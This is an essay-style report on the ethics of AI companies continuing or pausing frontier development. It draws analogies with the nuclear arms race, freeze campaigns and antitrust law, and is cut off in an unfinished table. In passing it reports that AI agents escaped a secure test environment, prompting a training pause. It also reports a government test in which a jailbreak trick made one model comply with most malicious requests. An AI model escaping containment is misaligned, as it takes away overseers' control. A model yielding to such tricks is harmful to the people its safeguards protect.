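A company decides what to train, so it is responsible for whatever its models do wrong because of its recklessness. If it concludes that a stronger model would be too dangerous but argues that a rival's would be worse, it is using the reasoning that Williams found too quick in George's case. The company could stop without closing. Irving describes a pause in which a company ends its capability research and moves those staff to safety work and products. Its shareholders would lose money, but that is a weaker excuse for continuing than George's need to feed his children.

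An employee is not usually the author of the model, so the complaint against her is complicity. Under SURA, as Alexander defines it, worried employees should quit whether they work on capabilities or on safety, even if they think their company is better than its competitors. Catholic moral theology makes finer distinctions. It always forbids formal cooperation, in which the helper shares the wrongdoer's aim, but it can permit material cooperation, in which she does not, if her help is remote enough and her reason is serious enough. An engineer who designs the training run for a more dangerous model is close to the wrong, if it is one, while a cook in the company canteen is far from it. A safety researcher has the best reason to work there, but she may be closer to the wrong than she thinks if the company uses her results to justify going ahead.

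The 1983 letter said that no Christian may rightfully carry out orders or policies deliberately aimed at killing noncombatants. It was less strict about work in the weapons industry, and promised the Church's support both to people who left for reasons of conscience and to those who stayed and kept examining their work. Leroy Matthiesen, the bishop of Amarillo, Texas, had gone further in 1981. He asked workers at the nearby Pantex plant, which assembled American warheads, to think about resigning. A fund offered to help those who resigned, but hardly anyone did.

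Scientists were no more willing to resign. Tallarita (2026), in *Why would anyone build it?*, finds that the reasons that kept the Manhattan Project's scientists at work are eerily similar to those AI developers give now. One who did resign was Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist. He had joined because he feared a German bomb, and he left at the end of 1944 after learning that Germany was not building one. The project continued without him. Security officers made him agree not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, so he stopped unilaterally but could not raise awareness.

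Jacob Coxon was under no such restriction in September 2026. He had spent three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. *What will actually cause AI to 'kill all humans'* (Geudens, 2026) reports that Coxon's resignation post drew more than 100 million views within days, and that he suggested a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. Three days after the post, Amodei called for a slowdown, though he gave other reasons for it. One resignation cannot have done much to slow Anthropic's research, but Coxon's warning reached far more people than it could have from inside the company.

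An employee can use public resignation only once, but if she stays she can still object, refuse particular tasks or report what she sees. If she stays on condition that the company behaves well, she needs to decide beforehand what would make her leave. The American bishops accepted nuclear deterrence on conditions but set no date for checking them, and fifteen years passed before 75 bishops said the conditions had not been met.

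## Whether a state's duty to protect its citizens extends to AI companies

Many people who disliked nuclear weapons would not call on their governments to give them up, because leaders who disarm alone put other people's lives at risk. The theologian Reinhold Niebuhr, writing in 1932, quoted the British politician Hugh Cecil's remark that no one has a right to be unselfish with other people's interests. George Kennan, the American diplomat who had devised the policy of containing the Soviet Union, wrote in 1985 that a government is an agent and not a principal, and that its first obligation is to the society it represents. Applied to nuclear weapons, the argument runs as follows:

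1. Citizens have placed their defence in the government's hands.
2. Someone who holds other people's safety in trust may not gamble with it.
3. A state that disarms alone gambles its citizens' safety on a rival's goodwill.
4. Therefore a government may not disarm alone, even if a private person with the same convictions would be right to refuse to fight.

The argument's weakness is that deterrence is also a gamble, because it relies on the rival's radar working and its leaders staying calm. A trustee who has to gamble either way should choose the smaller risk, so the choice again depends on the estimates that Lackey and Kavka disputed. Still, the argument shows that leaders may not endanger their citizens just to keep their own consciences clear.

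The duty to protect citizens has four main grounds:

- **Authority:** a government can make laws that bind everyone and raise taxes to pay for defence.
- **Consent:** in a democracy, citizens choose who will defend them and can reject a defence policy, as British voters could in 1983.
- **Monopoly on force:** the state forbids people to raise armies of their own, so it owes them the protection it stops them from arranging.
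- **Accountability:** voters, courts and legislatures can question leaders and remove them.

A government's duties to foreigners limit its duty to protect its own citizens. A lawyer must do her best for her client but may not bribe the judge. Similarly, a government may spend its health budget on its own citizens, but this does not entitle it to endanger foreigners.

An example with invented risks shows how much depends on this limit. Suppose that building a more powerful AI system lowers the chance of an attack that would kill every American by 10 percentage points, but adds 1 point to the chance of a loss of control that would kill everyone. There are about 340 million Americans and 7.9 billion other people. In expectation, building the system saves 34 million lives and loses 82 million, so someone who counts everybody equally should not build it. A government that gives each citizen the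 weight of three foreigners should build it, because building is the better choice at any weight above about 2.6. A government has some justification for favouring its citizens like this, though less when it is endangering foreigners than when it is distributing benefits. A company has no such justification unless it somehow takes on the government's duty.

### What a company has instead

An AI company can close a customer's account, but it cannot pass laws or levy taxes. Its terms of service do not make it its customers' defender, and most of the people its models might endanger are not customers. The company also does not stop anyone from protecting themselves. A hospital that relies on the company's model to find software flaws can fairly expect the company to keep that model running, but this does not oblige the company to build a stronger one.

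Anthropic can claim some accountability because it has the Long-Term Benefit Trust. But in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that the industry needs mechanisms that go further. He worried that neither governments nor companies could safely have full control of AI. He had earlier ranked AI companies just after authoritarian governments as a source of danger, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). He also recalled that the East India Company had become something like a state.

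The East India Company ruled much of India with its own army while answering to its shareholders. In 1783 Edmund Burke told Parliament that anyone with power over other people holds it in trust and must account for it. He concluded that Parliament should put the company's rule under commissioners. By the same reasoning, an AI company with state-like power has greater duties to the people it affects, but that power does not give it the right to endanger them in order to protect them.

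The company does have a stake in continuing: its market position, its staff's jobs and its investors' money. The American political scientist Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf thinks Amodei's worry about AI is genuine but clearly comes second to his commercial ambitions. Obligations to investors and staff are real, but they do not permit a company to endanger outsiders, any more than a pension fund may poison a river to pay its pensioners. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which gives its directors some freedom to stop, because they must balance investors' returns against a public purpose and the interests of people the company affects.

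Without the security argument, an AI company has the ordinary duty not to endanger others. A haulage firm may not send out lorries with bad brakes just because its competitors do. An AI company must likewise keep the risk to the public low, let outsiders check that it has done so, and stop if it cannot.

Emergencies are an exception. The common law has long allowed a private person to pull down a neighbour's house to stop a fire spreading through a town. A developer can therefore still argue that its work lowers the total danger, which is the expected-value argument in its original form. But anyone who destroys the house needs good reason to think the fire is coming and that no milder measure would stop it. A developer that relies on this exception also has to count foreigners equally, so in the example above it should not build the system.

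### Building on behalf of the democracies

A company might answer that it is helping to defend democracies. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that not building AI either deprives people of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". In a passage that Bauschard (2026) quotes in *The Race to What?*, he added that Chinese projects would run risks that American companies are carefully preventing. He thought that even if the projects avoided those risks, they could allow China to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

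Anthropic's *2028* (2026) offers some evidence that Chinese developers are less careful. As of 2025, only 3 of the 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results. In an American government test, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for American models.

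Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. A country might lead in chatbots but trail in factories, and a lead that lasts a month may not win a war. A very large American lead could also provoke China to attack Taiwan or American AI projects before the lead became permanent. Bauschard accuses Amodei of assuming that AI will obey the Chinese government while fearing that it will escape everyone else's control. This is unfair, because the passage Bauschard quotes covers both possibilities.

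Even if Amodei is right that someone should keep the democracies ahead of China, it doesn't follow that they have given Anthropic the job. The American government delegated defense work to a company in the Second World War, when it asked the chemical company DuPont to build and run the plant that made plutonium for the first atomic bombs. The government owned the plant, decided what it would make and accepted the liability, and DuPont agreed to a profit of one dollar. Anthropic, by contrast, owns its models and decides for itself which ones to train.

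A government contract does not give an AI company the state's duty to protect its citizens. In January 2026 The Decoder reported that critics were pointing to Anthropic's $200 million contract with the Pentagon and its partnership with Palantir, which supplies software to American immigration authorities. The Pentagon contract obliges Anthropic to supply what was ordered. It does not commission the next frontier model, just as an aircraft maker's contract does not let it decide how large the air force should be. The following month the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out because the company would not allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic may have been right to refuse, but a company that chooses which of the government's aims to serve cannot also claim to be only carrying out the government's wishes.

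Anthropic might say it is following elected leaders, since the Trump administration wants American laboratories to stay ahead of China. But Trump also rejected the slowdown that Amodei proposed. Amodei can go along with the first policy and oppose the second without contradiction, because a company needs permission to endanger the public but not to refrain from doing so. A demolition firm, for example, needs a permit to set off explosives but not to leave them unused. A company that thinks its work is vital to national defence could stop and invite the government to commission it. If the government declined, the company could no longer say it was building on the government's behalf.

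A company that serves a government also has divided loyalties. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025), who was Anthropic's head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee that AI companies have a responsibility to "put America's national security first". Yet *2028* describes the company's mission as making sure that humanity comes through the arrival of powerful AI safely. In the example of the 10-point and 1-point risks, putting America first could favour building a system that putting humanity first would rule out. Chhabra also urged the armed forces and intelligence agencies to use the best models from every American laboratory, a policy consistent with both the company's patriotism and its interest in sales. An opinion piece in The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, called it narrow and undemocratic to treat Anthropic's corporate interests as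 the national interest.

Other countries' citizens have even less say. Amodei wants democracies to form a coalition that shares chips among its members and denies them to adversaries, while each state keeps full authority over its own affairs. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* objects that rules are legitimate only if the people expected to follow them have helped shape them. It notes that the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspections were designed for rivals as well as friends. Whichever side is right, only governments can set up such an arrangement.

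### Who should set the pace

Karpf's main objection is that Amodei wants the public to trust the AI industry to regulate itself. For example, Amodei had compared the outside evaluators in his plan to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replied that bank supervisors are there because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He also asked who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic was advertising entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Evaluators who earned a fifth of that would eventually apply to work there, and any who earned the same would probably depend on the company's funders. Karpf thought the result would resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron.

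This is a strong objection to relying on voluntary inspection, but it is less fair to Amodei's whole programme. In June he had proposed that the government require independent testing of the most powerful models for four kinds of danger and have the power to block their release. His September essay also asked governments to make other developers let evaluators in. Karpf suspects that such rules would favour Anthropic, which already follows many of them. The details of a company's proposal matter. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's proposal was far more specific about overriding other laws than about how to measure danger or who would assess it.

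Karpf's objection also applies to companies that speed up. A developer that trains a stronger model as soon as it can sets the pace for its competitors and for everyone affected, and nobody elected it to do that either. If private companies should not decide how fast AI advances, the public should. Until it does, a company that slows down claims less power over other people than one that races.

A company's powers are narrower than a state's. It cannot order a rival to stop, inspect a rival's data centre without permission, restrict the export of chips or sign a treaty with China. It can lobby for rules that bind every developer, including itself, and publish evidence that governments lack, such as the results of failed safety tests. It can also stop its own work, although it may not be free to agree with its competitors to stop together.

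### The antitrust dispute

In the nuclear debate, multilateralists could say that disarming together was better than disarming alone, but it may be illegal for American AI companies to pause together. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, but they condemn some kinds outright, including agreements between competitors to limit output. A joint pause looks like an agreement of that kind. A company that pauses alone runs little legal risk because it has made no agreement.

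An effective joint pause is especially exposed to antitrust suits. Developers would need to make firm commitments, notify one another, check compliance and penalise cheating, which would help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed. Safety might not be a defence, since in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competing on price would endanger the public. A company that lost could owe three times the damages.

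The question reached court within a week of Amodei's essay. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued on 18 September on behalf of paying users across the country. They argued that the chief executives' public replies to Amodei amounted to an agreement to slow down, which would make subscriptions less valuable. They also cited a July statement in which senior employees of several laboratories acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The plaintiffs did not object to any company slowing down by itself, and Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they did not object to companies asking the government for regulation either.

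The suit looks weak on the public record, because the executives endorsed a direction without agreeing on a rate, a date or a penalty. But inviting competitors to cooperate can bring legal action even when the invitation is public. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took action against Valassis, a publisher of advertising inserts, after its chief executive used a call with investors to invite a rival to end a price war.

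Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government to mediate talks between the companies, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman saw no need to wait for this, though he said OpenAI would welcome consistent federal safety requirements. Each position makes sense for different measures. A company can let evaluators in without a waiver, but a shared limit on the rate of progress is much closer to what the Sherman Act forbids.

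An antitrust exemption for AI companies had some support in Congress. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. But Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* says the companies requested a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The administration's term "moat-digging" implies that they wanted to keep out competitors. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for both safety rules and antitrust exemptions. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request "a ruse".

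Most of the experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law but welcomed official guidance, such as letters in which the Justice Department says in advance whether it would challenge a plan. One warned that industries have often used safety as cover for standards that harm competition. Another thought that competition agencies lack the expertise, and perhaps the legal power, to weigh competition against safety, which would leave that decision to other regulators or to Congress.

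Until the government acts, an American AI company's safest legal choices are to stop alone or to continue while lobbying for rules that bind everyone. A company can stop alone for a while. Fortune reported that OpenAI paused training for a second time in late September after its agents again escaped a secure test environment.

### When a government orders the stop

Felstead thinks the cleanest solution would be a law requiring developers to stop when their models reach specified levels of capability. This would remove most of the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. It would also give the decision to the state, which does hold its citizens' safety in trust, so the security argument would again apply in full. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, argues that the slowdown would give China an advantage, especially in models that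 anyone can download and modify. Users had downloaded Qwen, a Chinese model of this kind, three billion times in six months. A company may treat this as a question of strategy, but a government has to consider whether stopping would leave its citizens vulnerable.

A government must also ask whether letting its AI companies continue puts its citizens at risk. Amodei wrote in June that a state has to protect its people from internal as well as external threats, and a laboratory that loses control of its AI is an internal threat. A government that lets its companies race is gambling its citizens' safety on those companies' competence. The trust argument, which rests on the state's duty to protect its citizens, therefore does not automatically favour building. The government has to compare the internal and external dangers and reduce both where it can.

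A government has more ways to protect its citizens than a company has. It can restrict chip exports, spy on foreign projects, strengthen its networks and negotiate with rivals. It can also stop the training of more powerful general models while developing drones and defences against cyberattacks. These measures can change which choice is right. In the earlier example, a government that gave each citizen the weight of three foreigners had reason to build the system, because it lowered the risk of attack by 10 percentage points. If other defences provided half of that protection, the system would lower the risk by only 5 points. Its weighted benefit would then be 51 million lives and its weighted loss 89 million, so the same government should order its developers to stop.

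## Freeze, no first use and minimum deterrence

Most people who feared the nuclear arms race did not want their own government to give up its weapons while its rival stayed armed. In the 1980s many of them supported one of three positions between disarming alone and racing:

- A freeze was a mutual, verified halt to the testing, production and deployment of new nuclear weapons.
- No first use is a pledge to use nuclear weapons only in reply to a nuclear attack.
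- Minimum deterrence means keeping only as many weapons as a state needs to make retaliation certain and unacceptable.

A freeze requires a rival's agreement, but a state can adopt no first use or minimum deterrence alone and still be able to destroy an attacker's cities. The table starts with the position that leaves a state with the fewest weapons.

| Position | What the state gives up | Must a rival agree? | How a breach would show | Main objection |
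|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disarming alone | All its nuclear weapons | No | Spies or inspectors find hidden weapons | It invites attack or blackmail |
| Minimum deterrence | Weapons it does not need for retaliation | No | Satellites see new silos or submarines | A small force can do little except threaten cities |
| Freeze | New weapons | Yes | Satellites or inspectors detect tests and production | It preserves the rival's advantages |
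| No first use | Nuclear replies to conventional attack | No | Usually only when the first weapon explodes | It makes conventional war more likely |
| Racing | Nothing | No | There is no promise to breach | It makes nuclear war more likely |

### The mutual freeze

In 1979 several American peace groups were campaigning for the United States to stop making and deploying nuclear weapons on its own. Wittner recounts in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* how Randall Forsberg, a young defence researcher, persuaded them to ask the Soviet Union to stop too, arguing that most Americans would then agree with them. Her *Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race* came out in April 1980. She explained in Time's *Thinking About The Unthinkable* that the goal "had to be simple, effective and bilateral" to get people involved.

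According to the National Academies' *The Nuclear Freeze*, Forsberg's proposal would have stopped nuclear tests, the production of plutonium and uranium for weapons, the assembly of warheads, and the testing, production and deployment of nuclear missiles and additional bombers. Each side could have maintained its existing weapons until the two agreed on reductions. In *Bilateral nuclear-weapon freeze*, Forsberg argued that the halt had to be complete so that satellites and inspectors could verify it. Any missile test breaches a complete halt, so observers don't have to work out whether each one is legal, as they must under a treaty that allows some tests.

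Existing stockpiles were a weak point of a production freeze. A contributor to a Federation of American Scientists discussion warned that if both sides kept many tens of tons of bomb material, either could add substantially to its arsenal after production stopped. Ten tonnes of plutonium would be enough for 2,500 more warheads, at about 4 kilograms each.

The freeze was very popular. In March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings backed it, and estimates of the crowd at the Central Park rally that June range from 700,000 to a million. That autumn, freeze measures went before about a third of the American electorate and won in nine of ten states, according to Wittner. New Jersey's passed with 66 per cent of the vote (Ballotpedia, *New Jersey Public Question No. 1 (1982)*). But turnout was not unusually high. Ranney (1983) put average turnout for the freeze measures at 37.6 per cent, compared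 with 40.2 per cent for all that year's referendums.

Congress was more divided. The House of Representatives rejected a freeze resolution by 204 votes to 202 in August 1982. The following May it passed a version with so many amendments that both sides claimed victory, and in October 1983 the Senate set the proposal aside by 58 votes to 40. The campaign then asked Congress to cut off money for particular tests and deployments as long as the Soviet Union stopped the same activities. Some of the freeze's support in Congress had depended on its being nonbinding. According to the National Academies chapter, the campaign lost supporters because members could no longer back the freeze and also vote for the new MX missile.

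Reagan objected that a freeze would preserve what he called the Soviet Union's "definite margin of superiority". Moscow had rejected an American proposal for a partial freeze in 1964 for the same reason, saying that the Soviet Union would be stuck in second place. On the left, Lens complained in *How Deep a Freeze?* that a freeze would leave some 30,000 American weapons in place, although the main resolution in Congress called for reductions afterwards.

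The columnist Charles Krauthammer called the freeze "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity". Conservatives who shared his view pointed to Europe, where the Soviet Union had already deployed hundreds of SS-20 missiles and NATO had not yet deployed the cruise and Pershing II missiles meant to counter them. A freeze in 1982 would have left the SS-20s in place and blocked the NATO deployment. They believed Moscow agreed to scrap the SS-20s in 1987 only because NATO had deployed its missiles. This is a good argument against a freeze in 1982 but a weaker one against freezes in general, since a freeze at another time might have favoured NATO.

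### Whether it moved Reagan

Historians disagree about how much the campaign achieved. Wittner credits it and other protest movements with turning Reagan towards disarmament. In April 1982, a month after the freeze resolution reached Congress, Reagan began saying that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". His aides took the campaign seriously enough to set up a group from several departments to oppose it. In the autumn of 1983, Reagan told his secretary of state that, if arms control remained an issue, perhaps he should propose to the Soviet leader that they eliminate all nuclear weapons.

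There is also evidence that protesters influenced one proposal, Reagan's November 1981 offer to cancel the new missiles for Europe if Moscow scrapped its own. According to an article on the History News Network, an American official told a British activist that the idea came from the protesters' banners. But these protesters were European, and the administration adopted the idea partly to weaken them.

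Sceptics can reply that Reagan disliked nuclear weapons before the campaign existed, and that it never made him stop building them. The first treaty came in December 1987, after Mikhail Gorbachev had taken power and the freeze campaign had shrunk. Wittner answers that Western peace activists influenced Gorbachev too. The campaign probably changed Reagan's rhetoric quite quickly, but its effect on his weapons programmes is much harder to establish.

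### The "Freeze AI" campaign

The campaign's successors in 2026 are more confident about what it achieved. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* recalls the million people in Central Park and adds that "Washington and Moscow stepped back from the brink". But 17 months after the rally, NATO began deploying its new missiles and the Soviet Union walked out of talks about them.

Climate activists, civil rights leaders and trade unions launched the nonprofit Irreplaceable in August 2026. It organised rallies in 50 American cities and campuses on 20 October. About two dozen people came to the rally outside OpenAI's San Francisco offices, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026). They wanted a pause so that the public and Congress could set rules.

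In *Freeze AI!*, Lovely (2026) argues for following the model of the 1980s nuclear freeze campaign. He argues that Forsberg succeeded because her demand was simple, ambitious and bilateral. Anyone could understand it without knowing about missile types, so the movement could bring together pacifists, retired admirals, trade unions and people who wanted a balanced budget. AI's critics are similarly varied. They worry about jobs, the environment, democracy and human survival, and may find it easier to agree on a halt than on detailed regulation.

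But the new campaign has dropped mutuality, one of the three qualities that Lovely praises. Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026) reports that the demonstrators called for a national freeze, which, like the law Senator Sanders wants, would have the United States stop alone. Forsberg had instead moved from a national halt to a mutual one. The campaigners might answer, as Lackey answered Hardin, that the United States cannot choose a mutual halt by itself. Forsberg's supporters dealt with the same problem by asking voters to request a halt from both superpowers.

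Rothman (2026), in *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, presents the model as a mistake, calls the people who have adopted it AI's "most dogmatic opponents", and revives Krauthammer's insult. Whether the old strategic objection applies depends on which freeze these opponents want. A mutual freeze would preserve whatever lead the United States has, so China would have more reason to complain, as Moscow did in 1964. Under a US-only freeze, Chinese developers could catch up with American ones and overtake them, so the objection applies more strongly than it did to Forsberg's freeze.

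*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposal by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, is closer to Forsberg's original freeze. It would halt dangerous advances everywhere but let people keep using current, safe AI, much as Forsberg would have let each side keep its existing missiles. The statement that AI companies' staff signed in July 2026 was also international, but milder. Fortune reported that the signers asked Washington to support work on tools for pacing AI development and did not ask any company to slow down yet.

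An AI freeze would be harder to verify than a nuclear freeze would have been in 1982. A ban on making new AI chips would leave millions already in use, just as a ban on making plutonium would have left the stockpiles. Engineers can also often get more out of an existing AI model by giving it better tools or more time to work on a problem, whereas a missile in its silo does not improve. A freeze on AI capabilities would therefore have to cover not only the training of new models but also some research, which satellites cannot detect.

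### No first use

NATO never promised not to use nuclear weapons first. If the Soviet army was winning a conventional war in Europe, the alliance might start a nuclear one. In the spring of 1982, four former American officials proposed in *Foreign Affairs* that NATO give up this option. They were George Kennan, Robert McNamara, former national security adviser McGeorge Bundy, and Gerard Smith, who had negotiated the first treaty limiting missiles. They argued that nobody had given a good reason to think a nuclear war in Europe could stay limited, so the threat to start one was becoming hard to believe. They thought NATO would do better to strengthen its conventional forces and rely on those.

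Four West Germans replied in the next issue. They argued that if the Soviet government no longer feared a nuclear response, it could treat an invasion as a calculable risk. Americans might regard a conventional war in Europe as less disastrous than a nuclear one, but West Germany would be the battlefield. Stronger conventional forces might have answered this objection, as McMahan also argued, but only if European voters paid for them.

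The other difficulty is that a pledge is easy to make. The Soviet Union promised in June 1982 not to use nuclear weapons first. After German reunification, officials found East German papers showing that the Warsaw Pact had rehearsed early nuclear strikes, and Russia dropped the promise in 1993. The papers do not prove that Soviet leaders would have broken it, because armies rehearse many plans they never carry out, but NATO was sensible not to rely on it.

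China has promised since its first nuclear test in October 1964 that it will never use nuclear weapons first under any circumstances. For decades its forces made the promise easier to believe, because China had few missiles, stored most of its warheads separately from them, and could not have destroyed the American or Soviet arsenal in a first strike.

### Promising not to use powerful AI against rivals

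A country that builds much stronger AI than its rivals might make a similar promise about how it will use that AI. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could do so. Restraint here means that the United States would not use AI to threaten the survival of other states, which the paper calls "trampling", even if it could do so easily. It does not mean slowing AI development. The promise is meant to prevent a war, because a nuclear-armed rival that expects to be trampled may attack first.

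They identify two reasons why rivals might not believe the promise. One is a shift in power. A promise is credible if the penalty for breaking it is large enough, but a state that dominates the world may no longer care about the penalty. Suppose the United States put $500 billion in the hands of a third party, to be lost if it broke its word. That is about a sixtieth of its current annual output. If AI made the economy ten times larger, the same sum would be a six-hundredth. The other is a shift in intentions. A government that sincerely means no harm today may have different leaders, or the same leaders with new ambitions, by the time it has the power to do harm.

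Nuclear pledges have the second problem but mostly avoid the first. If China used nuclear weapons first against the United States, it would still face retaliation from American submarines, whereas a state with a decisive advantage would face no comparable threat. An aggressive state would therefore gladly spend as much as a peaceful one to avoid being attacked while it was still vulnerable, so wasting money to show good faith proves little.

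Patell and Guest also consider making the promise physically hard to break. The United States might build AI that lacks the dangerous abilities or refuses to use them against other states, whoever gives the order. Developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably, and anyone with a copy of a model can train the refusals away for little money. A rival would also need to know that there was no second, secret model. Even a model that looks harmless might help invent a new weapon or build a successor that does not refuse. A milder version would add respect for other countries' sovereignty to the documents that set out how a model should behave. That would be some evidence of intentions, much as storing warheads separately was, but engineers can rewrite a document faster than an army can reorganise its missile force.

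The promise does not have to be fully believable to be useful. Suppose a rival will attack if it sees more than a 20 per cent chance that the United States will use AI to overpower it. It thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that AI can give anyone decisive power, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would then get it first, and an 80 per cent chance that Washington would use it. The product is 20 per cent, so even a slightly believable promise would make a difference. If the first two chances were 90 per cent each, the promise would have to lower the third from 80 per cent to about 25. These figures are invented, but they illustrate Patell and Guest's view that restraint is much easier to demonstrate while rivals are uncertain.

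A company cannot make this promise for its country. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military analysts treated Google DeepMind's achievements as an extension of American state power. A government's promise would also have to cover what the government might buy or seize from companies. Even a sincere promise would not reduce the danger of losing control of AI.

### How few weapons are enough

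Minimum deterrence requires a state to give up weapons, which goes further than a promise. Bundy wrote in 1969 that real political leaders would regard the loss of even one city as a catastrophic blunder, and the loss of ten as a disaster beyond history. In 2010 three American analysts, one of them a serving air force colonel, wanted a larger margin and proposed an arsenal of 311 warheads, when the United States had about 5,000.

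The number of warheads needed for minimum deterrence depends on how many would survive an attack and reach their targets. It can be calculated, but it changes with the enemy's technology. Suppose a state wants to be able to destroy ten cities, with one warhead each. Only the quarter of its warheads on a submarine at sea would survive an attack, and 80 per cent of those would work. The state then needs 50 warheads, since 50 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 10. If the enemy builds defences that stop half of the incoming warheads, the state needs 100. If the enemy also learns to destroy nine-tenths of the force before launch, instead of three-quarters, the state needs 250.

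A small force is poorly suited to anything except destroying cities, so minimum deterrence is hard to combine with Scott Sagan's advice to threaten only military targets. Minimum deterrence may also make allies doubt that they are protected. Cheating matters more when arsenals are small, because a hundred hidden warheads would double an arsenal of 100 but add only 1 per cent to one of 10,000.

For decades, China was the best example of a great power that seemed content with a small nuclear force. As late as 2020, American officials estimated its arsenal in the low 200s of warheads. In 2021, researchers used satellite images to find about 300 new missile silos under construction in its northern and western deserts. By 2024, the American estimate had passed 600 warheads, and officials expect more than 1,000 by 2030.

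One explanation for China's buildup is that American missile defences and more accurate conventional weapons made its old force too easy to disarm. China would then still be following minimum deterrence, with a higher minimum. Another is that its leaders want more than a minimum, for instance to discourage the United States from defending Taiwan. Outsiders cannot easily tell which is right, and this is a problem for minimum deterrence because a rival that sees 300 new silos will probably assume the worse explanation. China's no-first-use pledge has also become harder to judge from its weapons. Still, China kept a small arsenal for about half a century while the superpowers built tens of thousands of warheads, so a state can hold back for a long time without losing its deterrent.

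### Staying just behind in AI

A developer that followed a similar policy would stay close enough behind the leader to protect itself or keep its influence, without ever passing it. Many people thought this was Anthropic's plan in its early years. Patell and Guest mention a related idea for states, which is to deliberately preserve a balance of AI capabilities so that no country gains decisive power.

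It is hard to say how much AI is enough. Missiles hidden at sea deter a rival however many weapons it builds, but an AI model's protection usually depends on how capable the attacker's AI is. A model that finds most of the flaws in a hospital's software this year may miss flaws that next year's best model can find.

Even staying a fixed time behind the leader may not remain safe. Suppose the length of the tasks the best models can handle doubles every four months. A developer six months behind can then handle tasks about a third as long as the leader's. If the doubling time falls to two months, a developer still six months behind can handle tasks only an eighth as long. To stay at a third, it would have to cut the gap to three months, which means speeding up even more than the leader did.

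"Enough" has a meaning for particular purposes, such as protecting one program or preventing conquest, but little meaning for AI capability in general. If engineers can prove mathematically that a program has no flaws of a certain kind, a stronger model will not find one there. A country with missiles hidden at sea may also have enough to deter a rival with better AI, unless that AI can find the submarines or stop the missiles. Patell and Guest note that several demanding technical conditions would have to hold before AI could make nuclear retaliation tolerable.

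Checking that a developer was staying behind would also be hard, because it might have a better model it had not released, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. Staying close behind leaves the leader less time for extra safety work, and the follower's own models are nearly as dangerous. If every developer refused to go first, the frontier would stop advancing without a treaty, but, as with Howard's proposal, one developer willing to lead would be enough to restart it.

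## What happened when one side moved first

A freeze needed Moscow's agreement, while disarming alone meant giving up everything without it. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a course between the two. One side would begin alone with a small step, and the other side's behaviour would decide how much further it went. He called this graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction, or GRIT:

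1. A state announces a limited concession in advance, says that it wants to reduce tension, and invites its rival to answer with some step of its own.
2. It carries out the concession on time, whether or not the rival has promised anything, and in a way the rival can check.
3. If the rival answers, the state takes a somewhat larger step.
4. If no answer comes, the state stops. If the rival exploits the concession, the state resists.

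Osgood expected a suspicious rival to dismiss a state's first move as a trick, so he wanted the state to make several small moves before concluding that the rival would not reciprocate.

The state keeps enough weapons throughout to retaliate. Suppose it has 1,000 warheads, scraps 20 at each step, and stops after three steps without a response from its rival. It has lost 6 per cent of its arsenal and learned something about the rival. If it had scrapped all 1,000 at the start, it would have had no way to limit the damage. But the rival may ignore a concession small enough to be safe.

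President Kennedy came close to following Osgood's scheme in June 1963, when he announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Soviet newspapers printed his speech in full, and within two months the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had signed a treaty banning such tests. The treaty is uncertain evidence for the scheme, because the three governments had been negotiating about tests for years and both superpowers had just finished large series of tests.

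### Five cases

*Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026), a study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, compares three other cases in which Washington or Moscow moved first. South Africa and Ukraine went further and gave up every nuclear weapon on their territory.

| Who moved | What it gave up | What came back | How others could check |
|---|---|---|---|
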